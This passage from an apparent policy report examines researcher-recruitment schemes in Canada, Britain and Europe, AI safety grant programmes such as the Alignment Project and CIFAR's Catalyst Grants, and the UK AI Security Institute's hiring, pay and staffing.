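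Retention looks good. Of the first professors to approach the end of their seven years, 14 of 18 planned to stay at their university. The Canada 150 chairs, a single round of awards in 2017 worth C$117.6 million, brought in about two dozen people. Twenty were still active as chairs in 2025, and most of the chairs intended to stay in the country, according to University Affairs' *The C150 Research Chairs program is ending*. Intentions are weaker evidence than stay rates, but the contrast with the Swiss fellowships suggests that people are more likely to settle when they have a professorship as well as a grant.

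Universities can also gradually turn a recruitment scheme to other uses. The Canadian government created the ordinary Canada Research Chairs in 2000 partly to attract researchers from abroad. The programme's *Ten year evaluation* found that 32% of holders over the first ten years came or returned from abroad, and that universities used about half of the chairs to keep researchers they already had. Some of those researchers may have had no plans to leave. By 2010–14 only about one new holder in seven came from abroad. A later evaluation found that these recruits were also more likely than others to resign.

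### The drives of 2025 and 2026

Political pressure on American universities and cuts to research there led several governments to start new schemes in 2025. Canada's is by far the largest described here, at C$1.7 billion. It includes C$400 million for research facilities, and AI is among its priority fields. The table shows the parts of the scheme for which the government has named recruits, offered awards or set a target for the coming year.

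| Award | People | Cost | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research chairs | 64 named | C$504 million over eight years | C$7.9 million |
| Early-career researchers | 63 planned | C$37 million over six years | C$590,000 |
| Doctoral and postdoctoral awards | 659 offered | C$84.3 million over three years | C$128,000 |

The government announced the 64 chairs in August 2026. Forty-eight come from the United States, four from Britain and two from China, according to BetaKit's *Canada poaches 64 global scholars in bid to bolster domestic talent pipeline*. They have agreed to come but do not start until July 2027, so some may still change their minds.

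Some of the recruits gave American politics as a reason for moving. Chloé Arson, who studies how rock and soil behave in energy projects, said in University Affairs' *Ottawa announces 64 new research chairs in international talent attraction strategy* that the United States had no large-scale funding for projects like hers. Arson, originally from France, was also pleased to be moving to a French-speaking province. A researcher like her may leave because of American policy and choose Canada because of its funding. She counts as an additional recruit for Canada if she would otherwise have gone to France, even if she would have left the United States anyway.

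Of the 659 awards for younger researchers, 399 were for doctoral students and 260 for postdocs. According to NSERC's *Minister Joly announces major milestone with Phase 1 results*, they were offered to citizens of 72 countries, and a third of the candidates came from the United States. The announcement does not give the number accepted.

Britain's Global Talent Fund is much smaller, at £54 million over five years. The funding agency UKRI gives the money to 12 universities and research institutes, which choose whom to recruit and can spend the money on relocation and research. The target is 60 to 80 people, including the members of each recruit's team, according to UKRO's *UK universities and research institutes delivering the Global Talent Fund announced*. That works out at £675,000 to £900,000 per person.

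The fund had reportedly attracted 18 researchers by June 2026. Eight were in the first group, and The London Weekly's *UK boosts global science pull as top researchers join* reports ten more. The 18 alone are less than a third of the target, but the total would be 72, within the target, if each of them leads a team and brings three colleagues. All 12 institutions had recruited someone by June, according to the government's announcement, *More leading researchers brought to the UK*.

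France announced €100 million for its Choose France for Science campaign in April 2025, two months before the British fund was announced, according to Times Higher Education's *UK finally unveils £54 million global talent scheme* (2025). The EU's Choose Europe campaign includes seven-year "super grants" from the European Research Council. Specialists in research mobility doubt that the 30 or so grants on offer are enough to make much difference to the continent, according to Times Higher Education's *ERC banks on new 'super grants' to attract top researchers*. There appear to be no published figures for how many researchers have moved under either campaign.

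### How many of the recruits work on AI safety?

Five of Canada's 64 chairs have AI in their titles. Four of these appear to be about using AI to discover semiconductors, study nature, monitor the environment or improve electron microscopes. The fifth combines AI with the physics of complex materials. No title mentions AI safety, alignment or the evaluation of advanced models.

A professor's title describes only part of what they study. A physicist interested in AI might investigate how models learn, which can be useful for safety. Ethan Zuckerman's chair in the digital public sphere and Peter Jackson's in intelligence and security could both include harm from AI. We would need to review each professor's publications and plans to establish that none of them does AI safety research. But the list does show that the government did not use this round to build a visible AI safety group.

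The British recruits the government has described mostly work on other subjects too. Bryony DuPont, who is moving from Oregon State University to Strathclyde, uses AI to improve energy systems. Others study dementia and ageing, and *Talent success stories*, a government page about the fund, also mentions work against online disinformation. There is no breakdown by subject for Canada's 659 younger researchers. The official list of priorities puts AI in the same category as quantum technology and cybersecurity, so even a breakdown by category would not show how many work on safety.

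If one in a thousand suitable candidates worked on AI safety, a competition open to every science that chose 64 of them at random would have only a 6% chance of recruiting at least one safety researcher (1 − 0.999⁶⁴). The apparent absence of safety researchers among the recruits is therefore weak evidence that they don't want to live in Canada.

The rules also favour academic careers. Canadian universities appoint the new chairs as full professors, or as associate professors likely to be promoted soon. A university might hesitate to nominate someone who has spent five years testing models at METR and published little in journals, however useful she would be to a hub. Unless a government reserves posts for AI safety, most of its recruitment money will probably go to other fields.

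The numbers are small even for AI in general. Data from the company Zeki implied that Canada lost a net 85 AI researchers in 2025. The five professors with AI in their titles would offset about 6% of a loss that size.

### What does an additional recruit cost?

Canada's C$504 million for 64 chairs comes to C$7.9 million each. The cost per additional recruit depends on how many would have come without the programme, which nobody has measured. The table shows three possibilities. It assumes that all 64 researchers arrive and stay for the full eight years, and that the awards are the only cost.

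| Assumed additionality | Additional recruits | Cost per additional recruit | Cost per additional researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | C$7.9 million | C$1.0 million |
| 0.5 | 32 | C$15.8 million | C$2.0 million |
| 0.25 | 16 | C$31.5 million | C$3.9 million |

The true cost will be higher than C$504 million, which seems to leave out the extra money the government has promised for postdocs and facilities. Four of the chairs receive C$1.5 million a year and the other 60 receive either C$1 million or C$500,000. If 54 of the 60 receive the larger amount, the awards alone come to C$63 million a year, or exactly C$504 million over eight years. The C$400 million for facilities would add as much as C$4 million per chair if the government divided it equally among the 100 chairs it plans to create.

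Additionality, the share of recruits who would not have come without the scheme, is probably above one half. The Swiss fellowships achieved about one half with postdocs, who move often, and a professor with a permanent post and a laboratory is less likely to leave without a large offer. The Humboldt winners' answers also suggest a figure above one half. A figure as low as 0.25 would mean that three-quarters of the recruits would have come to Canada anyway, which is hard to believe of people at American universities, even in the present political climate.

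The table can also make the awards look more wasteful than they are. Most of a C$7.9 million award pays for research, which a professor who would have come anyway still does. If Canada would otherwise have funded equally good work by someone already in the country, recruitment cost only the amount it paid beyond that. But the full C$7.9 million is the right figure for a government whose main aim is to have one more leading researcher in the country.

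One chair costs as much as about 62 doctoral or postdoctoral awards. If half of those awards attracted someone who would not otherwise have come, each additional student or postdoc would cost about C$256,000. But AI safety is short of supervisors, so a hub might reasonably pay for another senior researcher before funding another 62 students and postdocs.

### Teams, students and time

Defenders of expensive chairs argue that each professor brings or trains many other people. The Canada Excellence Research Chairs had a median team of 29, and about 30 in information and communications technology. If the new chairs built teams of the same size, C$7.9 million would support a professor and 29 others, at C$263,000 per person. The new teams may be smaller, since the older chairs had at least C$20 million each, including the universities' matching funds.

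Most team members were already in Canada when they were recruited. In the evaluators' survey, 46% had been at the same university, and 29% of the rest had been at another Canadian institution. About 38% (0.54 × 0.71) came from other countries, or 11 people in a team of 29. Only about a quarter of the people who had come from abroad and then left a team were still employed in Canada. At that rate, about three of the 11 would still work in Canada after leaving the team. The survey's response rate was 37%, and people who had left the country may have been harder to reach.

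For AI safety, the local members could be the more valuable part of the team, because some may be new to the field. Holders of the Canada 150 chairs and their teams have trained nearly 1,000 students and postdocs since 2017, or about 40 per chair. Many of these trainees would presumably have found another professor in their field, but in a country with few AI safety supervisors, similar students might otherwise have trained in a different field.

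Evidence that recruits make their colleagues more productive is mixed. Universities with a Canada Excellence Research Chair published about ten more papers a year in the chairholder's field than comparable universities. A few exceptional teams accounted for most of this lead, and it disappeared when SSHRC/NSERC excluded the chairholder's own papers. Team members usually name the chairholder as a coauthor, so excluding those papers also excludes most of the team's work. The comparison therefore can't measure the team's output, but it shows no sign of a benefit to the rest of the university.

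Ash et al. found that in China, each colleague of a new recruit published about 0.1 more papers a year. A typical department had about 40 such colleagues, so it gained around four papers a year, but no more citations. There was no gain if the recruit had earned a doctorate in China, which suggests that colleagues benefited from knowledge from abroad and not just from extra money.

SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports a much larger estimate from a newer study. The study followed Chinese scientists who published in leading journals from 2003 to 2022, when the number returning each year rose from a few dozen to 1,409. One additional returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17% improvement in the citation scores of local scientists who had never worked with any returnee. That is surprisingly large for people who did not work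 together. Institutions that were improving anyway may have attracted more returnees, and the study's adjustment for how strong each institution already was may not remove this problem. The study also counted everyone who returned, whether or not a recruitment programme paid them.

Small countries may benefit more from such recruits than large ones. Coda-Zabetta and colleagues describe research on American evolutionary biology departments, where a leading scientist's arrival improved the quality of later recruits but not the output of existing staff. In a similar analysis of Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand, existing staff also became more productive, largely through papers they wrote with the newcomer. A new AI safety hub would probably resemble these countries more than the United States, as long as it had some local researchers for the recruit to work with.

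Defenders are right that the results take time. Moving a research group to another country means finding new students, partners and equipment, and the Canadian evaluators describe a "recovery period" after professors arrive. If Canada's new chairs have the same three-year dip as the Chinese recruits, their output won't rise above what it would otherwise have been until about 2030. Governments can learn much sooner how many people arrive and what happens to candidates who narrowly missed an award. The Swiss study was possible only because the funder had kept its grades for both rejected and successful applicants.

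A large team can also shrink quickly when its funding ends. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, who uses AI to discover materials, left Harvard for Toronto with a Canada 150 chair and built a laboratory of about 40 people. In 2025, that chair and another were about to end and he was losing his American funding, so he expected to have ten people left by 2026. Canada's new chairs offer some protection, because holders may be able to renew them for four more years at half the original value, according to the University of British Columbia's *Canada Impact+ Research Chairs Program*.

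## Which scholarships, postdocs and grants exist for AI safety, and do they move anyone?

Most public money for AI safety research pays people to do projects where they already work, so it moves few of them to another country. The largest fund, the UK-led Alignment Project, accepts applicants from anywhere but ends a grant if its holder changes university. Britain also offers up to five large fellowships to researchers who move there from abroad, but these cover all AI research, not only safety.

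The table shows the main British and Canadian programmes. The last two rows are for AI in general.

| Programme | Money per award | Number of awards | Who can lead | Tied to the country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led, 2025) | £50,000 to £1 million | 60 | Researchers with an employer or host organisation | No |
| Challenge Fund (UK, 2025) | £50,000 to £200,000 | 25 to 100, if it spends its full £5 million | Researchers at universities and non-profits | No |
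| Systemic safety grants (UK, 2024) | Up to £200,000 | 20 | Researchers at universities, companies and public bodies | Yes, must be based in the UK |
| Catalyst Grants (Canada, 2025) | C$100,000 for one year | 10 | Academics with a Canadian affiliation | Yes, through the affiliation |
| Catalyst Projects in the social sciences and humanities (Canada, 2025–26) | Up to C$70,000 a year for two years | Up to 6 planned | Academics at Canadian universities | Yes, through the post |
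| Turing AI Global Fellowships (UK, 2026) | Up to £4.5 million over five years | Up to 5 | Leading AI researchers living abroad | Yes, must move to the UK |
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs (2026 round) | C$571,000 on average | 42 | Academics at Canadian universities | Yes, through the post |

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million for alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. New partners had raised the total to £27 million (about $36 million) by February 2026, when the first awards came out, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private funder, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment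 project*.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 backers. The public money comes from the British, Canadian and Australian AI safety and security institutes, CIFAR, the British funding agency UKRI, and ARIA, which funds high-risk research in Britain. Four are technology companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The rest are philanthropies and investors, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

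OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company has no say in which projects are funded, and that its money lets the fund accept more proposals that have already passed expert review. OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 projects at the average award.

Winners can also receive computing power. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits so that academics could run larger experiments than they usually can. Companies can apply too, but instead of a grant they may receive venture capital in exchange for shares.

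The institute's announcement confirms that there were 60 projects, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the number of countries as eight. The exact sum is less certain. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) described the fund as distributing "up to £27m", while the project's website now gives the amount awarded as over £27 million. If winners received £27 million, the average award is £450,000. If that total includes £5 million in computing credits, the average in cash is about £367,000.

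The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 applications and accepted 60, which is under 7.5% of all applications and about 60% of the shortlist.

Applicants begin with a short expression of interest, as the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* explains. Institute researchers judge whether the proposal is relevant, feasible and innovative, whether anyone could act on the results, and whether the team can deliver them. Each shortlisted applicant then spends about four weeks improving the plan and budget with a "research sponsor" from the institute, who does not sit on the panel that assesses the final version. A selection board decides, and each funder can also score applications by its own criteria.

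Some of the winners are best known for work in other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the training of AI models more predictable. Such grants can bring new people into AI safety, whereas the grant to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that already specialised in it, only pays for more research.

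Most projects last between six months and two years. The institute promised a second round for summer 2026, but now says on its website that a similar programme is unlikely this year. Researchers who took temporary posts on the first 60 projects therefore can't rely on a second grant to extend them. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants.

### Britain's earlier grants

The UK AI Security Institute's first grant programme was for systemic safety, meaning the effects of AI on institutions, infrastructure and society. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* announced the programme in May 2024 for applicants based in the UK. More than 300 applied. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, which an expert panel assessed before the institute chose 20, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.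 Each grant was £200,000 or less, so the 20 cost at most £4 million, under half of the £8.5 million budget. The government had said that the most promising projects could receive more money later.

All 20 projects have a lead at a British organisation, and only two list partners abroad, in Montreal and Brisbane. The grants went well beyond London, Oxford and Cambridge, to universities such as Edinburgh, Nottingham, Leeds, Coventry and Ulster. But several projects concern everyday uses of AI rather than serious harm from advanced systems. One studies synthetic data for self-driving cars, and another studies an AI guide to investment. The programme probably did more to interest British academics in AI risks of all kinds than to expand AI safety research in the narrower sense.

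In March 2025 the AI Security Institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund to researchers anywhere in the world. It covered the misuse of AI, the protection of critical systems, and human oversight. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* and the institute's *Grants* both say that priority would go to work that would not happen without the money. This condition is sensible but hard to enforce, since every applicant has a reason to say that no one else would pay. The fund closed to applications in August 2025, according to the government's Contracts Finder (2025).

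### Canada's safety programme at CIFAR

The Canadian government gave CIFAR C$27 million to run the part of Canada's AI safety institute that funds research by outside academics. The programme's directors wanted to build a community of AI safety researchers, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). They chose to begin with known or emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten human survival.

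The first ten Catalyst Grants reflect this choice. They include work on foreign disinformation, code written with AI, and attacks that make language models misbehave. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, the Toronto professor who expected his laboratory to shrink, has a C$100,000 grant to make automated chemistry laboratories safer. The money could keep one or two of his staff employed for a year.

Canada also pays for four projects within the Alignment Project. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year costs C$660,000 in total, which leaves enough of the C$1 million commitment to fund a second year for only two projects. All four leaders work at Canadian universities, and three already held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The fourth, Yonatan Kahn of Toronto, uses simulated data from high-energy physics to study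 how AI systems learn.

A further call, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), was open to social scientists and humanities scholars with faculty posts at Canadian universities. They could apply to study, for instance, lessons for AI governance from the regulation of nuclear power or aviation. CIFAR planned up to six projects, and in March 2026 it announced over C$1 million for work of this kind. The three rounds together come to about C$3 million, or a ninth of the programme's budget.

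Requiring grant-holders to have a Canadian post does not always keep their work in Canada. Gillian Hadfield, one of the first ten grant-holders, was on leave from Toronto and at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore when Brooks announced the awards. If she does the research in Baltimore, some of the benefit will go abroad. But the grant may also help her stay connected with Canadian colleagues and make it easier for her to return.

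### What is there for students and postdocs?

AI safety grants reach students and postdocs mostly through their supervisor's budget. The Alignment Project will pay doctoral students for their work on a project but will not fund a whole four-year PhD, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Students can lead an application only if the university employs them.

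The fund will also pay a postdoc's salary, but its timetable makes it difficult to recruit one from abroad. The institute advises that projects it funds directly should last four to six months, and it prefers winners to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement. When several applicants pointed out that hiring takes longer than that, the institute replied that they could allow for it in their schedule. Even so, few people will move to another country for six months' work, so academics with a short grant will probably hire someone nearby.

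CIFAR's Catalyst Grants are closer to a postdoctoral programme. They support postdocs who join a national group of AI safety fellows, and CIFAR offers to help winners of the later call find candidates. The postdocs could come from abroad, although Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the grants an investment in "homegrown talent".

Students can also apply for general awards, such as those in Canada's recent recruitment drive, but they compete for these with people from many other fields. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has funded doctoral students and postdocs in AI safety since 2021, but it is not taking applications in autumn 2026.

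### Fellowships and chairs for senior researchers

The *Turing AI Global Fellowships* are the clearest British attempt to bring leading AI researchers into the country. EPSRC, the part of UKRI that funds engineering and physical sciences, planned up to five awards of up to £4.5 million each. Applicants could have any nationality but must have lived outside the UK for at least two years. Fellows have to move to the UK before the fellowship starts and spend at least half their working time on it.

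The fellowships have no places reserved for AI safety, but safety researchers are eligible, including those from companies, governments and non-profits. They therefore suit someone without a conventional academic career better than Canada's new professorships do. The work must produce new AI techniques, models or theory, so a new method for detecting deception in language models would probably qualify, but running existing tests on each new model probably would not.

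To host a fellow, a university needs at least £25 million in active AI research funding, and it can submit no more than two applications. Fellows will therefore go to universities that already have large AI groups, where they will find colleagues and students, but it will be almost impossible for a smaller university to use the scheme to start a safety group. The fellowships can begin as late as February 2027, so it will take years to learn how many fellows stay.

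Canada's equivalent is older and much larger. In May 2026 CIFAR appointed 22 new AI chairs and renewed 20 others at a cost of C$24 million, bringing the total to 143 (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*). The announcement mentions safe and trustworthy AI as one of several subjects but sets no quota for it.

The chairs have nonetheless given Canada many of the people who now receive its safety grants. Linglong Kong, whose chair CIFAR renewed in May, leads one of the four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project. Foutse Khomh, whose chair was also renewed, shares one of the first Catalyst Grants. Canada spent years building a large group of AI researchers and can now pay some of them fairly small sums to work on safety. A country without such a group would first have to recruit or train one.

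### Other countries

Few other governments seem to pay for AI safety research outside their own institutes. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) compares the G7 countries and the EU, focusing on research into AI and cyberattacks.

- Japan's institute tests models but commissions no outside research.
- Germany's new institute has not funded any so far, although the research ministry opened a call on AI and IT security in 2024.
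- France has not specified how its institute would award grants.
- The US institute does not fund outside research. The National Science Foundation supports some at universities, but its budget is under pressure.
- The EU announced research support in July 2026, including a topic on making models robust against attack. It had not settled whether independent researchers would benefit.
- Italy has set aside up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, but invests it in companies.

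Besides CIFAR, Canada's research council and its signals-intelligence agency jointly fund multi-year projects on robust, secure and safe AI. Each project is worth several million dollars, and the researchers can publish the results.

The comparison leaves out Singapore, South Korea and Australia, so it doesn't show whether they have their own national safety grants. Australia's institute contributes to the Alignment Project. Contributing lets the institute support alignment research without building a selection process, though researchers in other countries may do much of the work.

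### Does the money require anyone to move?

The Turing fellowships are the only programme in the table that requires researchers to move. Britain's systemic grants and Canada's safety grants go to people who already have a base in the country. These grants can draw local academics into safety work and give them a reason to stay, and they may pay for a postdoc from abroad, but they do not recruit project leaders from abroad.

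The Alignment Project accepts applicants from any country, but its funders sign the grant agreement with the researcher's university and terminate it if she moves to another one. Suppose a researcher in Toronto has a one-year grant and Oxford offers her a job after four months. If she accepts, she loses the remaining eight months of funding, even though the British government leads the programme and would presumably like her to work in Britain. The rule also discourages researchers in Oxford from leaving for Toronto. Most grants last no more than two years, so the rule is more likely to delay a move than to prevent one.

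A country that wanted to attract researchers could let them bring such a grant at no extra cost. A fellowship that its holder could take to any country would be riskier for a hub. London might gain from one, since it has several safety employers and many researchers want to work there. A city with a single small institute would be more likely to end up paying for its own researchers to leave.

Grants to people abroad can still help the country that pays for them. The UK institute's sponsors typically speak to grant-holders every month, so they hear about results early and get to know researchers the institute might later want to hire. Recruiting this way is slow and uncertain, but it costs little once the grants exist.

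### What should funders record?

Announcements of these awards list the winners and their institutions but not where the winners lived before. Davidson reports that the Canadian chairs programme has "recruited and retained" more than 140 researchers, but this figure combines people who came from abroad with people who were already in Canada, so it does not show how many moved there.

Funders should record the country, employer and field of every grant-holder, and of every student or postdoc a grant supports, one year before the award and again one, three and five years after the money ends. The field matters as much as the country, because an economist who spends a year on alignment and then goes back to auctions has done some useful research but has not permanently enlarged the AI safety field.

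Funders should also follow the applicants they turn down, as the Swiss study of postdocs did. The Alignment Project could compare its 60 winners with the 41 shortlisted teams it rejected. With groups this small, only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance. For example, if 80% of the winners but only 55% of the rejected teams still worked on safety three years later, the grants would probably be part of the reason.

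Such a comparison assumes that the two groups were similar to begin with. The Paris Peace Forum cites a study of American health research in which reviewers of the same proposal agreed little more often than they would have by chance. If reviewers of AI safety proposals disagree as much, many of the shortlisted applicants who won funding will have been about as good as those who didn't, which makes the two groups useful to compare.

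### Should a state institute fund outside research?

In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri advised the UK institute against becoming a research funder. They consider its technical staff its most valuable asset and worry about overstretching them. They would prefer it to focus on work that only it can do, such as helping to set standards for British companies that test AI. The institute has been awarding grants for some time, so their advice implies that it should stop.

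Supporters reply that the field needs many people whom no institute could employ. At the Alignment Project's launch, Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences said the project should "attract brilliant minds from other fields". A professor of economics at Yale is unlikely to join the British civil service but may work on alignment for a year if someone pays for it. OpenAI adds that outsiders can explore ideas that do not suit any company's plans, and that some of this work would still be useful if today's main methods fail. OpenAI thinks the UK institute is well placed to choose projects because it already has partners, reviewers and a mandate to deal with serious risks.

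Public grants also make researchers less dependent on a few donors. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had a research fund that committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. When FTX collapsed in 2022, the fund closed and the researchers it supported suddenly lost their funding.

A programme like the Alignment Project needs roughly 2,700 hours of staff time, or 1.6 years of one person's work, assuming that the institute's researchers spend 20 minutes on each of 800 expressions of interest, ten hours helping each of 101 shortlisted teams, and two hours a month for a year on each of 60 projects. This would be negligible if spread over 100 technical staff, but only people who know alignment research can do it. If ten specialists shared the work, helping the shortlisted teams would take up about two-thirds of their working hours for four weeks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's concern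 is therefore reasonable for a small team at busy times, especially if a company has just offered the institute a new model to test before release.

If each of the 60 projects funded one researcher for a year, and half would have found other funding, the institute would have added 30 researcher-years of work for less than two years of staff time. It could not have used the same money to hire more staff, because partners such as OpenAI gave it for outside research.

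However, company money could create a conflict of interest. The institute tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies back the fund. Even if they have no say in which projects win, the institute would have a reason to avoid offending them if it needed their donations for another round.

Another agency could take over much of the work of running grants. EPSRC and Innovate UK, both part of UKRI, ran the reviews for the systemic grants and left the final choice to the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to develop research agendas with ARIA on subjects such as AI verification, so they do not object to it influencing what others study. If UKRI or ARIA managed the grants, the institute could set the priorities and choose among the best proposals. Applicants would lose some of the help they now get from the institute's researchers, unless it still lent a few of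 them to the most promising projects.

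## How did Britain's AI Security Institute recruit, and can it keep its people?

The UK's AI Security Institute grew from a small team in 2023 to more than 100 technical staff by March 2026. It offered quick hiring, salaries well above normal civil service pay, influence on ministers and the chance to test AI models before release. But its highest standard salary is a tenth or less of what some recruits could have earned at a frontier AI company, and in autumn 2026 the American government interrupted its access to new models. At least three early or senior members have left, but there appear to be no published figures for total departures.

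### How many people work there, and what does it cost?

Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute* lists about 30 technical staff and a budget of £50 million a year. The page is undated but discusses tests from April 2024, so it probably describes 2024 or early 2025. The September 2025 list of safety organisations had 50 technical staff at the institute. By March 2026, the institute's own website gave the number as over 100. DSIT (2026), the government department that then housed the institute, used the same figure in its annual report.

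*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May carried by The Star, puts AISI's total staff at roughly 100. That is probably too low, because in June AISI listed its policy, operations and strategy teams separately from its "100+ technical staff". The New York Times may have mistaken the technical figure for the total.

The institute may not have doubled its technical staff in the six months after September 2025, because the estimate of 50 came from an outsider and could have been too low. If the list's other figures were right, an institute with 100 technical staff would have employed 59% of London's technical safety researchers, not 42%.

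Published budget figures also differ. DSIT has set aside £240 million for the four financial years from April 2026, or £60 million a year. The Star gives £360 million without stating a period. If that includes all funding since 2023, the institute had about £120 million for its first three years, or £40 million a year, which is not far from the wiki's £50 million. The American institute will receive about $10 million this year, an eighth as much as its British counterpart.

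Salaries for technical staff take up a small part of this money. If 100 technical staff earn an average of £110,000, their pay and pensions cost about £12.8 million a year before employment taxes, or 21% of the budget. The institute also has to pay for other staff, computing and grants, but it could probably afford higher salaries if the government allowed them.

### Hiring without open competition

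British government departments normally have to fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition, which takes much longer than hiring at AI companies. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this recruitment, was told in 2024 that the people the institute wanted were used to starting work within about a week of applying.

The law lets the Civil Service Commission exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute argued that it had to start work quickly and needed technical skills that the rest of government did not have. The two organisations then tried out "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for an agreed type of role, provided that it assessed them in an agreed way, including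 technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored how the institute used the approvals and later allowed it to make more of these appointments. It has since extended the method to other public bodies.

Open competition protects the public against favouritism and gives a chance to people the recruiters have never heard of, which matters in a field where newcomers depend heavily on contacts and references. The Commission tries to limit the risks of exceptions to open competition through regular reporting, and it publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

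The method probably helped the institute grow, but it is hard to tell by how much because the Civil Service Commission gives no figures for how many people were hired this way or how long it took. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing leading technical people into government, but their evidence is the Commission's article, in which the Commission and the institute's chief technology officer praise their own arrangement.

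Recruitment may still take more than a week. AISI asks technical applicants for a CV and a short statement, then gives them one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. A company might make an offer before the institute finishes. But the institute tailors the process to each candidate, so it can presumably move faster for someone it particularly wants.

### What does the institute pay?

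Technical staff receive a civil service salary plus a technical allowance. The table shows the full pay scale from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers and engineers. The last column shows the pension contribution, calculated at the advertised rate of 28.97% of base salary.

| Level | Total salary | Civil service base | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
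|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

The allowance adds between 63% and 101% to the base salary, so a researcher at the institute can earn twice as much as a colleague on the same base pay who doesn't receive it. The pension is less generous than it looks, because the employer's contribution is calculated without the allowance. At level 7, the contribution is 15% of total salary. Senior leaders can earn more than £145,000, but level 7 is the highest level for other staff.

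Google DeepMind advertised for safety researchers in the United States at $174,000 to $253,000. At the exchange rate in The Star, the institute's £145,000 is about $195,000, in the lower half of that range. The institute's lowest salary, about $87,000, is half of DeepMind's lowest. The two employers may want different amounts of experience, and American salaries are generally higher than British ones.

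Advertised salaries understate the pay gap, because technology companies often give staff much of their pay in shares and bonuses. The Star reports that many people at the institute gave up packages worth several million dollars. Someone who turned down $2 million a year to earn £145,000 would lose about $1.8 million a year. Doubling all technical salaries would cost the government about £11 million a year, which the present budget might cover, but this person would still earn only a fifth of the company's offer.

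Founders and early recruits gave up the most. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a value of $900 billion. At that value, ignoring dilution by later investors, shares worth $10,000 in early 2023 would be worth $2.25 million. Hogarth called his decision "expensive". A researcher who still owns shares in an AI company might have to make a similar choice before testing its models.

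The low pay also tends to select applicants who care a great deal about the work, and who may therefore be less likely than most to leave for money. Xander Davies, for example, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard, and by the age of 25 he led its red team, which attacks AI models to find weaknesses in their safeguards. But a salary that suits a single 25-year-old may not suit the same person ten years later with children in London.

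### Access to ministers

Few companies can offer a safety researcher much influence on government. The institute advertises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, and its senior staff do have them. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she joined the institute as chief technology officer in 2023, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, also made her his AI adviser. The government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, said she would report directly to him and the science secretary.

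This access has continued after a change of prime minister. Under Andy Burnham, Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In November the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, published an open letter to him, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

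Most researchers will meet ministers much less often than the institute's leaders do, but they can still affect policy. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to become one of the institute's research directors, was asked in his first few days to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. Researchers can also influence policy through officials. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes a training course, developed with a member of the institute, that has reached more than 400 civil servants.

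The institute's success is hard for another country to copy quickly. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and the people it attracted. These all came together in 2023, so nobody can tell how well the salaries or faster hiring would have worked without a prime minister who wanted the institute to succeed. Irving thinks success also builds on itself, because officials who see results from unusual methods then allow more of them.

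### How much does recruitment depend on model access?

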